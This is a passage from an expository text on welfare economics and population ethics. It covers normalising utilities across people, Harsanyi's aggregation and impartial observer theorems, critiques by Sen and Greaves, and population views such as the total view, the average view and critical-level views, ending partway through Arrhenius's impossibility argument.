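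Rescaling separately for every choice can also make a group's preferences cyclic. If three people rank x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every normalisation of this statistical kind can produce such cycles if we redo it for each choice. They prefer one scale for all the choices someone might face, but admit that it is harder to use, because we would need to know roughly where today's options fall among all possible ones.

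### Giving everyone the same spread

In the example with four options, the variance is 0.1875 for Ann's utilities and 0.25 for Ben's, so their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 0.43 and 0.50. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation turns Ann's 1 into 2.31 and each of Ben's 1s into 2.00. Ann's favourite gets more weight because she likes only one of the four options, while Ben likes two.

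Cotton-Barratt and colleagues justify this by their "principle of equal say". A person who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the result, so we can measure anyone's say by how far their utilities are from a list of identical numbers. If we use straight-line distance, the nearest such list to Ann's utilities is 0.25 for every option. The distance is proportional to her standard deviation, so giving people equal say means giving them equal variance. Other distance measures lead to other normalisations, including range normalisation.

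Their other argument is about voting power. They ask how much a person could expect to gain, judged by her own preferences, from a tiny increase in the weight they are given. They prove that only variance normalisation makes this gain equal for everyone when we measure it on the normalised scale.

They also give an example meant to show that range normalisation gives too much weight to black-and-white views. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony and the best is ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. After range normalisation, lying is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so she mustn't lie. Variance normalisation gives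 the ban on lying less weight, because a theory on which every act is either right or wrong has a large variance for its range. It likewise gives less weight to a person who finds every option either perfect or intolerable.

But variance depends on how we count the options. Suppose S is just R on a different day of the week. If we remove S from the list, P ties with R. If we keep S and list three versions of P instead of one, R beats P by 2.12 to 2.00. Duplicates don't affect range normalisation. To avoid arbitrary counting, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight each option by the probability it has before any evidence comes in. People may disagree about those probabilities, so comparing Ann with Ben requires using the same set for both.

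### Agony, annoyance and the utility monster

Suppose we know the true common scale. Ann's utility ranges from −100 (agony) to 0 (no pain), and Ben's ranges from −1 (annoyance) to 0 (no annoyance). We can spare only one of them. Under the sum rule, we should spare Ann. But range normalisation makes the two ranges equal, so her agony and his annoyance count as equal losses. If two people were in Ben's position, their annoyance would outweigh her agony. Variance normalisation has the same problem here because each person has only two utility levels.

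A scale that covers a whole lifetime would usually fix this, because Ben could be in agony on some other occasion, so his annoyance would take up only a small part of his range. It wouldn't help if annoyance were the worst Ben could ever feel. Health economists use a related method, with full health at 1 and death at 0 for everyone.

Even on a true common scale, one person's utilities can dominate the sum. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, who gain far more from resources than other people lose by giving them up. Suppose a hundred patients are due one dose each, and a dose is worth 5 points to everyone except Ann. If every extra dose is worth 1,000 points to her, then under the sum rule she gets all hundred doses and the other ninety-nine patients stay in pain. The same problem arises if someone's losses are enormous, because we would have to accept almost any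 harm to other people to spare her a small setback. Edgeworth accepted a milder version of this, and thought that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should receive more of the means to it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that someone could believe that people's ranges really do differ and still shrink a monster's utilities out of fairness. This would stop Ann from taking all the doses, but the same adjustment made her agony count for no more than Ben's annoyance. Limiting how much anyone's stake can count affects both cases because each involves one person with much more at stake than the others. A utilitarian who wants Ann's agony to count in full therefore has to accept the monster, if there is one. There probably isn't one among humans, given the shared biology that Browning and Veit cite.

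### When people exaggerate

If we have to ask people for their utilities, they may lie. Without any normalisation, Ann could simply multiply her numbers by ten. Range normalisation cancels that out, but she can still misreport the options in the middle. Suppose that there are three options, and that these are Ann's and Ben's true utilities after range normalisation:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
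| Ann | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

Y wins if both people are honest. If Ann claims that Y is worth 0 to her, Y's total falls to 1.0 and her favourite, X, wins.

Some people defend variance normalisation by arguing that it discourages such lies, since extreme reports have more variance and get scaled down. Ann's lie lowers her top score from 2.43 to 2.12, but that isn't enough to deter her. X still beats Y by 2.58 to 2.31, whereas Y would have won by 3.77 to 2.90 if she had been honest. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by someone who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, states that no normalisation that respects the Pareto principle is immune to lying unless it makes someone a dictator.

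Noticeable steps are harder to exaggerate when the experimenter can check the answers. In a blind test, Ann can hide that she feels a difference between two weights, but she can't fake feeling one. The experimenter has no such check on how much she likes X.

### Allowing a range of exchange rates

We could also use a range of exchange rates instead of a single one. Sen proposed this in 1970 and called it partial comparability. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another if its total utility is higher at every rate in the range. If its total is higher at some rates and lower at others, we leave the two outcomes unranked. When every positive rate is allowed, we can rank only the pairs that the strong Pareto principle ranks. As the range narrows, we can rank more pairs.

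Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models comparisons as a ranking of psychophysical states, which combine a person's mind with their physical circumstances, and leaves some pairs of states unranked. He also applies the model to changes within one life, since comparing Ann at twenty with Ann at seventy can be as hard as comparing her with Ben.

In the example with P, Q, R and S, suppose again that one of Ben's original points is worth between 0.5 and 2 of Ann's. Then P is worth 1 of Ann's points, and R between 0.5 and 2. Both are better than Q, but we can't rank them against each other.

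Partial comparability handles agony and annoyance much better than range normalisation does. Suppose we estimate that Ben's annoyance is as bad as 1 of Ann's points, but we could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so the exchange rate is between 0.1 and 10. Ann's agony, at 100 points, is worse than Ben's annoyance at every rate in that range. If several people share Ben's annoyance and the same rate applies to all of them, her agony is still worse at every rate when there are fewer than ten of them. Between ten and a thousand, we get no answer because the ranking depends on the rate. Above a thousand, their combined annoyance is worse at every rate.

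Averaging over the band doesn't fill the gaps, because which option wins depends on whose unit we use, and we introduced the band because we didn't know how Ann's and Ben's units compare. Suppose one of Ben's points is equally likely to be worth half of one of Ann's or two of hers. Its expected value is 1.25 of Ann's points, so R beats P. But one of Ann's points is then equally likely to be worth two of Ben's or half of one of his, so its expected value is 1.25 of Ben's points, and P beats R.

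Leaving gaps in the ranking is also a problem, because a group can switch between unranked options and end up with something plainly worse than it started with. Suppose the group starts at R, where Ann has 0 and Ben has 1. It switches to P, which is neither better nor worse than R, and then to a new option, also unranked against P, where Ann has 0 and Ben has 0.9. The incomplete ranking allows both switches, but Ben has lost 0.1 and Ann has gained nothing. To avoid this, the group would have to remember the options it gave up and refuse any later option that is worse than one of them.

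## Does Harsanyi's theorem justify the sum?

Putting Ann's and Ben's utilities on one scale lets us add them, but it gives us no reason to add them rather than multiply them or look only at the lower one. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham told lawmakers to sum pleasures and pains without saying why, and that John Stuart Mill was not explicit that he meant a sum. Harsanyi published two theorems, in 1953 and 1955, that he believed supplied the missing argument. Both start from how people rank lotteries, so utility here means von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. The main dispute is whether those numbers also measure well-being.

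### The aggregation theorem

Take a fixed group of people and a finite list of outcomes. Each person ranks all the lotteries over those outcomes, and there is also a social ranking, which we can think of as the ranking of a moral observer. The theorem of 1955 has two premises:

- Every person's ranking, and the social ranking, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The ranking is complete and transitive. It is continuous, so if x is better than y and y is better than z, some lottery between x and z is exactly as good as y. It is also independent, so if p is better than q, a 30% chance of p is better than a 30% chance of q when the other 70% is the same in both cases.
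- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking treats them as equally good. This is Pareto indifference.

By the first premise, we can give each person i a utility function U_i that ranks lotteries by their average utility, and the observer a function U_0 that does the same. The theorem states that there are then numbers w_1 to w_n and c such that, for every lottery p,

U_0(p) = w_1·U_1(p) + w_2·U_2(p) + … + w_n·U_n(p) + c

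So social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, and the constant does not affect the ranking. Mongin (1994) calls this one of the most fascinating results of early social choice theory. The result is surprising because neither premise involves adding one person's utility to another's.

A two-person example shows why Harsanyi's theorem gives a sum. A doctor can give the last dose of painkiller to Ann, to Ben or to nobody, or split it between them. Each patient's utility is 0 without the dose, 0.4 with half of it and 1 with all of it. Let w_Ann be the rise in social utility when Ann gets the whole dose, and w_Ben the rise when Ben gets it.

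| Option | Ann | Ben | Social utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the dose | 0 | 0 | c |
| Ann gets it | 1 | 0 | w_Ann + c |
| Ben gets it | 0 | 1 | w_Ben + c |
| They split it | 0.4 | 0.4 | ? |

Another option is a lottery with a 40% chance that Ann gets the dose, a 40% chance that Ben does and a 20% chance that nobody does. Its average utility is 0.4 for each of them, so both are indifferent between the lottery and the split. By Pareto indifference, the two options have the same social utility. The observer also values a lottery at its average utility, which here is 0.4·w_Ann + 0.4·w_Ben + c, the formula in the theorem.

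If a second dose becomes available and both patients can have a full one, no lottery over the first three options is as good for both of them. However, a coin toss between "both" and "nobody" gives each patient an average of 0.5, and so does a coin toss between "Ann" and "Ben". The two tosses must therefore be equally good, so the social utility of "both" is w_Ann + w_Ben + c. The same method works for negative utilities. If an option leaves Ann at −1 and Ben at 0, a coin toss between that option and giving Ann the dose averages 0 for both, as "nobody" does, so the option's social utility must be c − w_Ann.

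The two coin tosses also show why someone might reject the premises. The toss between "Ann" and "Ben" is certain to leave one patient relieved and the other in pain, while the toss between "both" and "nobody" gives them the same outcome however the coin lands. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality valuable in itself has a principled reason to prefer the second toss, and so to reject Pareto principles for lotteries. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the other premise in 1967. An observer might think it equally good for Ann or Ben to get the dose and still prefer to toss a coin, because that gives both a fair chance. The independence axiom doesn't allow this preference. Harsanyi rejected such exceptions, and in the title of a 1975 paper he asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality".

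Another doubt is that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities, whereas real patients may all favour a treatment because each wrongly expects to benefit from it. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people have the final say over their own tastes, but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

### Negative weights

Pareto indifference does not require the weights to be positive. An observer with U_0 = U_Ann − U_Ben satisfies both premises, because if Ann and Ben are each indifferent between two options, the difference between their utilities is the same in both. For this observer, relieving Ben's pain makes things worse. Ben's weight can also be zero, so that his utility doesn't count at all.

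Stronger Pareto principles rule these weights out. If an outcome that is better for everyone must be better overall, Ben's weight can't be negative, since otherwise a tiny gain for Ann and a huge gain for Ben would together count as a loss. His weight can still be zero while Ann's is positive, which makes Ann a dictator. Under the strong Pareto principle, giving Ben the dose is an improvement if it is better for him and no worse for Ann, so his weight, like everyone's, must be positive.

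Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add a condition that Harsanyi assumed without stating it. For each person, there must be two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. Without this condition, the weights may not be unique. If Ann and Ben rank everything alike and we assign them the same utilities, then weights of ½ and ½ yield the same social utility as weights of 2 for Ann and −1 for Ben. Social utility still rises whenever Ben's utility does, despite his negative weight.

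A negative weight is different from a negative utility. Suppose the dose moves Ben's utility from −8 to −5. With a weight of 1, social utility rises by 3, even though Ben is below zero before and after. With a weight of −1, it falls by 3, as it would if he went from 5 to 8. Adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities removes the negative ones, with the constant c changing to compensate, but no permitted rescaling removes a negative weight, because the observer who holds it counts any gain to Ben as a loss, however well off he is.

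### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi's other result, the impartial observer theorem of 1953, concerns what someone would prefer if she had an equal chance of being each member of society. Suppose she ranks lotteries over being a particular person in a particular outcome, and that her ranking and everyone else's satisfy the expected utility axioms. Suppose also that if she knew she would be Ben, she would rank lotteries as Ben does. Then she ranks social prospects by a sum of utilities, one representing each person's own ranking of lotteries. Strictly, she maximises the average, but as Harsanyi notes, this is equivalent when the number of people is fixed. Rawls later used a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, to argue for maximin, but his chooser doesn't follow expected utility theory. Harsanyi's observer also has to compare being Ann with the dose to being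 Ben with it, and Olga and Neil, who disagreed about the lives of bankers and academics, would set different exchange rates here.

### Is it well-being that gets added?

Sen accepted that a social ranking that meets Harsanyi's premises is a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, but he denied that this makes it utilitarian. Utilitarians want to add up well-being. The utilities in the theorem describe how a person ranks lotteries, and the differences between them need not match differences in well-being. The economist John Weymark set out this argument formally in 1991. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, report that Broome calls a doubt of this kind "the standard objection".

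Suppose felt well-being has a scale of its own, which is the same for Ann and Ben, and that each of them ranks lotteries by the average *square root* of their well-being. Both are then cautious. They prefer 36 for certain (square root 6) to a coin toss between 100 and 0 (average square root 5), although the toss has the higher average well-being. If the observer gives both square roots a weight of 1, two possible outcomes compare like this:

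| Outcome | Well-being (Ann, Ben) | Total well-being | Total von Neumann-Morgenstern utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 100, 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Even | 36, 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Bentham's sum is higher for the lopsided outcome, while the observer's sum is higher for the even one. The observer gives extra weight to gains in well-being for the worse-off, which is prioritarianism rather than utilitarianism.

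Sen wrote that there is "no obligation" to talk only about von Neumann-Morgenstern values when we discuss welfare. Harsanyi answered that Sen would have us maximise a sum of these utilities and then refuse to call them welfare, which he described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi plainly missed Sen's point, but that there were good reasons for missing it.

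Greaves's argument starts with words that are precise enough to rank things but not to measure them. Suppose a team has to carry cubic parcels through doorways, and someone asks whether a parcel twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but if it means twice the volume, a doorway about 26% wider is enough. Everyone agrees which parcels are bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't determine which of these meanings is right, so the question has no answer until somebody picks one. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was in the same position before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better for the person living it, and sometimes that one gain was larger than another, but their usage didn't fix an exact scale. Harsanyi then chose the scale that lotteries provide. On that meaning, if his premises are true, overall good is a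 weighted sum of well-being, and there was no earlier precise doctrine that he failed to prove.

Greaves considers what else could fix the scale. We might count the distinguishable states of happiness between two points, much as Edgeworth did, or use a physical quantity such as the firing rate of certain neurons, if happiness turns out to depend on one. We might also try to split a life into parts whose contributions add up, such as health, education and housing, but she doubts these parts are separate enough. The count of states and the firing rate might have little to do with how much a change matters to someone. The lottery scale does reflect how much it matters, because it is built from judgements about which risks are worth taking. Greaves calls her conclusion about the word's meaning tentative.

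Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen differently. They start with the utility functions in the classical utilitarian sum and assume that the sum's ranking satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. From this they derive that those functions must be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Greaves objects that this assumes a precise notion of well-being independent of lotteries, which she thinks we lack.

Her reply is more convincing for the goodness of a whole life than for pain. If Ann's pain has an intensity that depends on her nervous system, it is a factual question whether her lottery utilities track it, and Greaves grants that the critics would be right if "well-being" definitely referred to some such scale. But these critics then have a problem of their own. In the square-root example, compare 36 each for certain with a coin toss that gives Ann and Ben either 100 each or 0 each. Total well-being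 averages 100 under the toss and is 72 without it, so Bentham's sum favours the toss, although both of them would be better off, by their own rankings, with the certain 36. Greaves draws the general conclusion that if well-being has a separate scale of this kind, Harsanyi's premises refute even weighted utilitarianism. A utilitarian about felt well-being must either give up the Pareto principle for lotteries or hold that people who are cautious in this way misjudge what is good for them. (The essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the risk of choosing what is worse for everyone to argue for a sum in AI design.)

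### Where the weights come from

Even if the lottery scale is the right one for each person, the theorem gives us a weighted sum, while Bentham wanted an unweighted one. Greaves accepts this criticism. The weights depend on how we scale each person's utilities. If we multiply Ann's numbers by ten, we can keep the same ranking by dividing her weight by ten. We can therefore make any positive weights equal to one by rescaling the utilities. An observer who cares a tenth as much about Ben's relief as about Ann's can divide Ben's numbers by ten and then say she gives both people equal weight.

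The theorem also deals with one set of individual rankings at a time, so an observer could lower Ben's weight when his rankings change, for instance because he takes up boxing. Mongin and d'Aspremont argued that equal weights need a further condition connecting different sets of rankings, such as that the social ranking stays the same when people swap preferences. Karni and Weymark show that a condition within a single set is enough. Under their axiom, two lotteries are equally good if, after range normalisation, one person gains d by moving from the first to the second, another loses d, and everyone else is indifferent. For Ann and Ben, this gives w_Ann·d − w_Ben·d = 0, so their weights are equal.

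Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this involves a moral judgement. They treat people as if everyone had the same capacity for well-being, whether or not they do, so the problem of Ann's agony and Ben's annoyance remains. Harsanyi would have set the rate by estimating real gains, using his argument that people who are alike in every observable way feel alike.

If such comparisons are impossible, the weights must come from somewhere else. On one view, the premises already include the comparison. A complete social ranking must rank giving Ben the dose against every lottery that might give it to Ann. Suppose the observer is indifferent between Ben getting it for certain and a lottery with a 50% chance that Ann gets it and a 50% chance that nobody does. Then w_Ben is half of w_Ann, and the observer has set an exchange rate before the theorem is applied. Karni and Weymark attribute a version of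 this view to Mongin, who holds that an observer who satisfies the independence axiom is implicitly comparing gains and losses.

Others regard comparability as a result of the theorem, since no single premise assumes it. Broome argues that when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we also determine that it is the greater benefit. The right scale is then the one on which everyone's good adds up to the general good. This makes it hard to explain why anyone's weight is what it is. The natural explanation for why Ben's relief counts for half as much as Ann's is that he gains less, but on this view "he gains less" only repeats that his relief counts for less. A prejudiced observer could say the same, and we would have to show that her ethical judgement was wrong without appealing to how much Ben gains.

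The philosopher Jacob Nebel rejects both views in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022). He argues that Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't require interpersonal comparisons, provided we treat the weights as constants with units instead of bare numbers. Prices are constants of this kind. Three apples at $2 each and two litres of milk at $1.50 a litre cost $9, and nobody has to decide whether three apples are more than two litres of milk. If we count apples in dozens, the price becomes $24 a dozen and the bill is still $9. Similarly, Ann's weight would be an amount of overall good per unit of Ann's utility, and Ben's an amount per unit of his.

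This avoids the contradiction in the first section, where rescaling Ann's numbers from u to 3u − 5 changed the ranking. If her weight has a unit, it falls to a third when her numbers triple, the constant changes to offset the 5, and the ranking stays the same. The contradiction arose because we applied a fixed rule to numbers without units. In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel questions how such rules relate to measures of well-being, and notes that the facts about well-being, like those about physical quantities, don't single out one scale.

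It is unclear what would determine the amount of good per unit of Ann's utility, whereas markets set the price of apples and physicists can measure constants. Somebody still has to judge whether it is better to relieve Ann or Ben, even if the judgement is no longer about who gains more. The price comparison also leaves no room for Bentham's idea that equal gains count equally whoever receives them. If Ann's and Ben's gains have no common measure, no gain of hers equals a gain of his, and calling their weights equal makes no more sense than calling $2 an apple the same price as $2 a litre.

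## Does adding go wrong when some utilities are negative?

Harsanyi's theorem does not require utilities to be positive, and the coin-toss argument for the sum worked just as well with Ann at −1. Whether adding goes wrong when someone's utility is negative still depends on what zero stands for and on whether the same people exist in all the outcomes we compare.

### What zero can mean

A utility of −5 can mean several different things:

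| What zero stands for | What −5 means |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Only that the outcome is worse for the person than one with a higher number |
| A neutral feeling | The person feels bad |
| An experience no better than none | The person would be better off unconscious for that time |
| A life no better than non-existence | The life as a whole is bad for the person living it |
| Death | Dying now would be better for the person than living on in this state |
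| The status quo | The person is worse off than at present |

A woman giving birth may be in great pain and still not want to be unconscious for it. Someone who faces a final year of agony might be better off dying now, although her life as a whole has been well worth living. And a millionaire who loses half his money is below zero if zero is the status quo, but his life may still be very good.

When a choice affects who will exist, the relevant zero is the one for whole lives. Comparing a life with non-existence is awkward, because a person who never exists is neither well nor badly off. Gustaf Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, avoids this problem by comparing a life with one that has no good or bad components, which for a hedonist means a life without pleasure or pain. Blackorby and colleagues instead use a test of preference, in which a rational,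 self-interested and fully informed person whose life is below zero would prefer to have none of its experiences. Theories of well-being may disagree about where zero falls. A life of a few happy days is above zero for a hedonist, but perhaps not for someone who thinks a good life requires achievement.

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have no meaningful sign, because their zero is arbitrary. Ann's utilities are 0 for an evening at home, 4 for the cinema and 10 for a concert. Subtracting 6 from each makes two of them negative but doesn't change any of her choices. Her choices among these options therefore can't show whether an evening at home is good or bad for her. To give the sign a meaning, we have to pick a reference point, such as an evening of dreamless sleep, ask where Ann ranks it, and set it at zero.

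### The same people in every outcome

Suppose option A gives Ann 10 and Ben −40, while option B gives Ann −5 and Ben −20. The totals are −30 and −25, so the sum rule favours B. If we add 100 to every number, A gives 110 and 60, B gives 95 and 80, and B still wins, by 175 to 170. In general, if person i has utility a_i in option A and b_i in option B, and we add a constant c_i to both, then

Σ(a_i + c_i) − Σ(b_i + c_i) = Σa_i − Σb_i

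The constants cancel, so we could even set Ann's zero at a neutral feeling and Ben's at the status quo without changing the ranking. (Products are different, because adding a constant can change which of two products is larger.)

So we can use the sum rule to rank outcomes for a fixed group without knowing whether anyone is below zero. But the total doesn't show whether an outcome is bad in itself, since moving the zero changed B's total from −25 to 175. Someone may still object that Ben's suffering should count for more than the number assigned to it, or that no benefit to Ann can offset it. This is an objection to how the sum weighs gains and losses, and it applies whether the utilities are positive or negative.

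### When the number of people varies

Now suppose that Ann exists in both outcomes and Ben in only one. Ann's utility is 5 in both, and Ben's is −1. The totals are 5 without Ben and 4 with him. If we add 10 to every utility, the totals become 15 and 24, and the ranking reverses. The 10 added to Ben's utility doesn't cancel, because it appears in only one total. When one outcome has n people and another has m, adding c to everybody's utility changes the gap between the totals by (n − m)·c.

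Adding utilities in such cases requires a real zero. Blackorby and colleagues propose fixing two points on each person's scale, with a neutral life at 0 and an excellent life at 1. If each person's utility is on an interval scale, fixing these points leaves no freedom to rescale, so we can compare everyone's levels and gains. Like List's stipulation about deprivation and plenty, this assumes that moving from the lower fixed point to the higher is an equal gain for everyone.

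### The total view

The total view ranks populations by the sum of everyone's utilities, where a neutral life has a utility of zero. If nobody else is affected, adding a life below zero makes things worse, and adding any life above zero makes them better.

One attraction of the total view comes from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is ill, and if she conceives now, her child will have a permanent handicap. If she waits a few months, she will have a child without it. Waiting seems better, but it isn't better for either child, because each choice produces a different child who could not have been born otherwise. The total view explains why she should wait, since it ranks outcomes by how much well-being they contain, regardless of who has it.

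The same feature leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion in 1984. Ten billion people with excellent lives at 100 have a total utility of one trillion. If 1.1 trillion people have lives at 1, barely worth living, their total is 1.1 trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher. Parfit pictured such lives as containing little beyond "muzak and potatoes". All the utilities in this example are positive, so negative utilities don't cause the problem.

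Negative utilities make the problem worse. If we add a billion people in torment at −100 and raise the number of people at 1 to 1.2 trillion, the total is still 1.1 trillion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls this the very repugnant conclusion and points out that someone could accept the ordinary repugnant conclusion but reject this one by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

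It is hard to avoid the repugnant conclusion just by abandoning the sum, as Parfit's mere addition paradox shows. Here is a version with numbers:

| Population | Utilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | 10 |
| A+ | 10 people at 10, 10 more at 4 | 7 |
| B | 20 people at 8 | 8 |

A+ is A with some extra people whose lives are worth living, so it seems no worse than A. B has a higher average than A+ and is equal, so it seems better than A+. If we can compare all three, B must be better than A. We can repeat these steps from B, adding people at a lower level and then evening things out, until we have an enormous population with lives barely above zero.

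Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg, accept the repugnant conclusion. Others question where the zero level of welfare lies. Christoph Fehige has suggested that no life is above zero, in which case the conclusion never applies. But Arrhenius thinks a reasonable theory of welfare should roughly respect ordinary judgements about which lives are good.

Parfit suggested instead that some goods are superior to others, so that no amount of muzak and potatoes makes up for the loss of Mozart. But we can get from excellent lives to drab ones by small steps. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* starts from the assumption that a large enough increase in numbers can always make up for a slight drop in everyone's welfare. If we apply this repeatedly, we reach the repugnant conclusion. Defenders of superior goods must say that at some step, no increase in numbers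 is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), Arrhenius has shown that they face a similar problem within a single life. They must accept that some number of days of one kind is worth more than any number of days that are only marginally worse, perhaps by a pinprick.

A more radical reply is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. If existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, we can ignore people who would exist in only one of the outcomes. But then two future populations with no members in common are equally good or can't be compared, even if everyone in one is happy and everyone in the other is in agony.

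### The average view

We could instead rank populations by average utility. The ten billion people at 100 would then rank above any number of people at 1. A would also rank above A+ in the mere addition paradox, so the first step of that argument would fail.

The average view can also imply that we should add misery. Suppose ten people have lives at −10, and we could create one more person at −5 without affecting the others. The total falls from −100 to −105, but the average rises from −10 to about −9.5, so on the average view we should create the person. Parfit described a hell in which most people's lives are much worse than nothing. The average view implies that people there ought to have children, because sadistic tyrants have promised to make any new children suffer slightly less than their parents.

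This happens because the average view makes no use of zero. If we add 100 to every utility, the same case has ten people at 90 joined by one at 95. The average rises by the same amount as before, so the view treats adding a slightly happier person to a happy group the same as adding a slightly less tormented one to a tormented group. The average view does require comparing levels between people, since the constant has to be the same for everyone. Blackorby and colleagues report that if we can compare levels and differences but have no fixed zero, the average view is the only one that satisfies certain further conditions. They take this as a reason to bring in a zero.

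On the average view, adding a miserable person can even be better than adding happy ones. If ten people each have a utility of 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at 70 lowers it to 85.

Ng proposed a compromise, which he called theory X′. It multiplies average utility by

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of people and k is between 0 and 1. Each extra person raises f(n) by less than the one before, so the theory behaves like the total view in small populations and like the average view in large ones. It avoids the repugnant conclusion because f(n) never exceeds 1/(1 − k).

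Like the average view, theory X′ can also favor adding a miserable person when everyone else is even more miserable. With k = 0.9 and ten people at −10, it opposes adding someone at −5, because the score falls from −65.1 to −65.5. With twenty people at −10, it approves, because the score rises from −87.8 to −86.9. Ng accepts that his theory can count adding good lives as bad, but says that choosing k close to one avoids this in the most compelling cases.

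The philosopher Theodore Sider described a theory that ranks happy lives starting with the happiest and unhappy lives starting with the unhappiest, and gives each life less weight than the one before it in its ranking. Adding a good life then always raises the score, and adding a bad one always lowers it. But suppose fifty people have lives at −10, and we add one person at −10 and one at 1. The new life at 1 gets full weight because it is the only happy one. If each weight is k = 0.9 times the one before, the new life at −10 gets a weight of about 0.005 because it is the fifty-first unhappy one. Adding both people therefore raises the score by about 0.95. Sider didn't endorse the theory, because it can also favour inequality.

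### Critical levels and the sadistic conclusion

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount α from each person's utility before adding:

Σ(u_i − α)

The total view sets the critical level, α, to zero. Blackorby and colleagues recommend a positive α because they find the repugnant conclusion unacceptable. If α is 2, each life at utility 1 contributes −1, so 1.1 trillion such lives are far worse than ten billion excellent ones.

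They also argue for using one fixed level. Suppose that adding someone at level 2 to some population makes things neither better nor worse, and that our ranking never depends on the utilities of people whom a choice doesn't affect. Then 2 must be the break-even level for every population. On the average view, the break-even level is the existing average, so whether it is good to have a child could depend on how happy people were thousands of years ago.

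A critical level moves the point at which a life counts as an improvement, and this has an unwelcome result. Compare two additions to an unaffected population, again with a critical level of 2:

| Addition | Score |
|---|---|
| One person at −10 | −10 − 2 = −12 |
| Twenty people at 1 | 20 × (1 − 2) = −20 |

Critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed amount from each person's utility before summing, can rank adding one miserable person above adding twenty people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion. He also derives a stronger version that compares whole populations. If the fixed amount is 2, a million people in torment at −100 score −102 million, while 103 million people at 1 score −103 million, so the world where every life is worth living ranks as the worse one.

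The name is a little unfair, because critical-level views count both additions as bad, including that of the miserable person. Many small losses can add up to more than one large loss. Arrhenius notes that the philosopher Erik Carlson has doubted whether the conclusion is unacceptable. The deeper objection is that a life at 1 shouldn't count as a loss at all, since it is good for the person living it and harms nobody. Defenders of critical-level views accept that such lives count as losses in order to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

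Gregory Kavka suggested treating lives between zero and the critical level as neutral, so that adding them is never bad. But suppose adding a person at level 1 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding her at level 1.5. Then the two additions must be equally good, even though she is better off at 1.5.

Hammond and the economist Partha Dasgupta avoid subtracting α by setting zero at the critical level. A neutral life then has negative utility, and a person with negative utility may have a life that is good for her.

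### What Arrhenius proved

In 2000, Arrhenius proved that these difficulties don't come from any particular formula. His theorem covers every complete and transitive ranking of populations that depends only on people's welfare. No such ranking can meet all of these demands:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, it is the better population.
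- A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average, when everyone's welfare is positive.
- Some number of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. (This rules out the repugnant conclusion.)
- Adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare. (This rules out the sadistic conclusion.)
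- Adding enough excellent lives and one slightly negative life is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.
- If adding some people who are worse off than the existing ones is bad, then adding a greater number of even worse-off people is at least as bad.

The proof builds a circle of populations. Suppose, for example, that a thousand lives at 100 are enough to meet the requirement of avoiding the repugnant conclusion, that a hundred are enough to make up for one life at −1, and that lives from 1 to 4 are barely worth living.

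| Population | Total | Average | Score with a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 201,000 people at 2 | 402,000 | 2.0 | −603,000 |
| Q: 1,100 at 100, 199,900 at 1 | 309,900 | 1.5 | −695,100 |
| R: 1,100 at 100, one at −1 | 109,999 | 99.9 | 104,494 |
| S: 1,000 at 100, 101 at 4 | 100,404 | 91.2 | 94,899 |
| T: 1,000 at 100, 200,000 at 3 | 700,000 | 3.5 | −305,000 |

P is at least as good as Q, because its welfare is equally distributed and higher on average. Q is at least as good as R, because it adds people with positive welfare to the 1,100 excellent lives, while R adds someone with negative welfare. R is at least as good as S, because a hundred extra excellent lives make up for the one life at −1.

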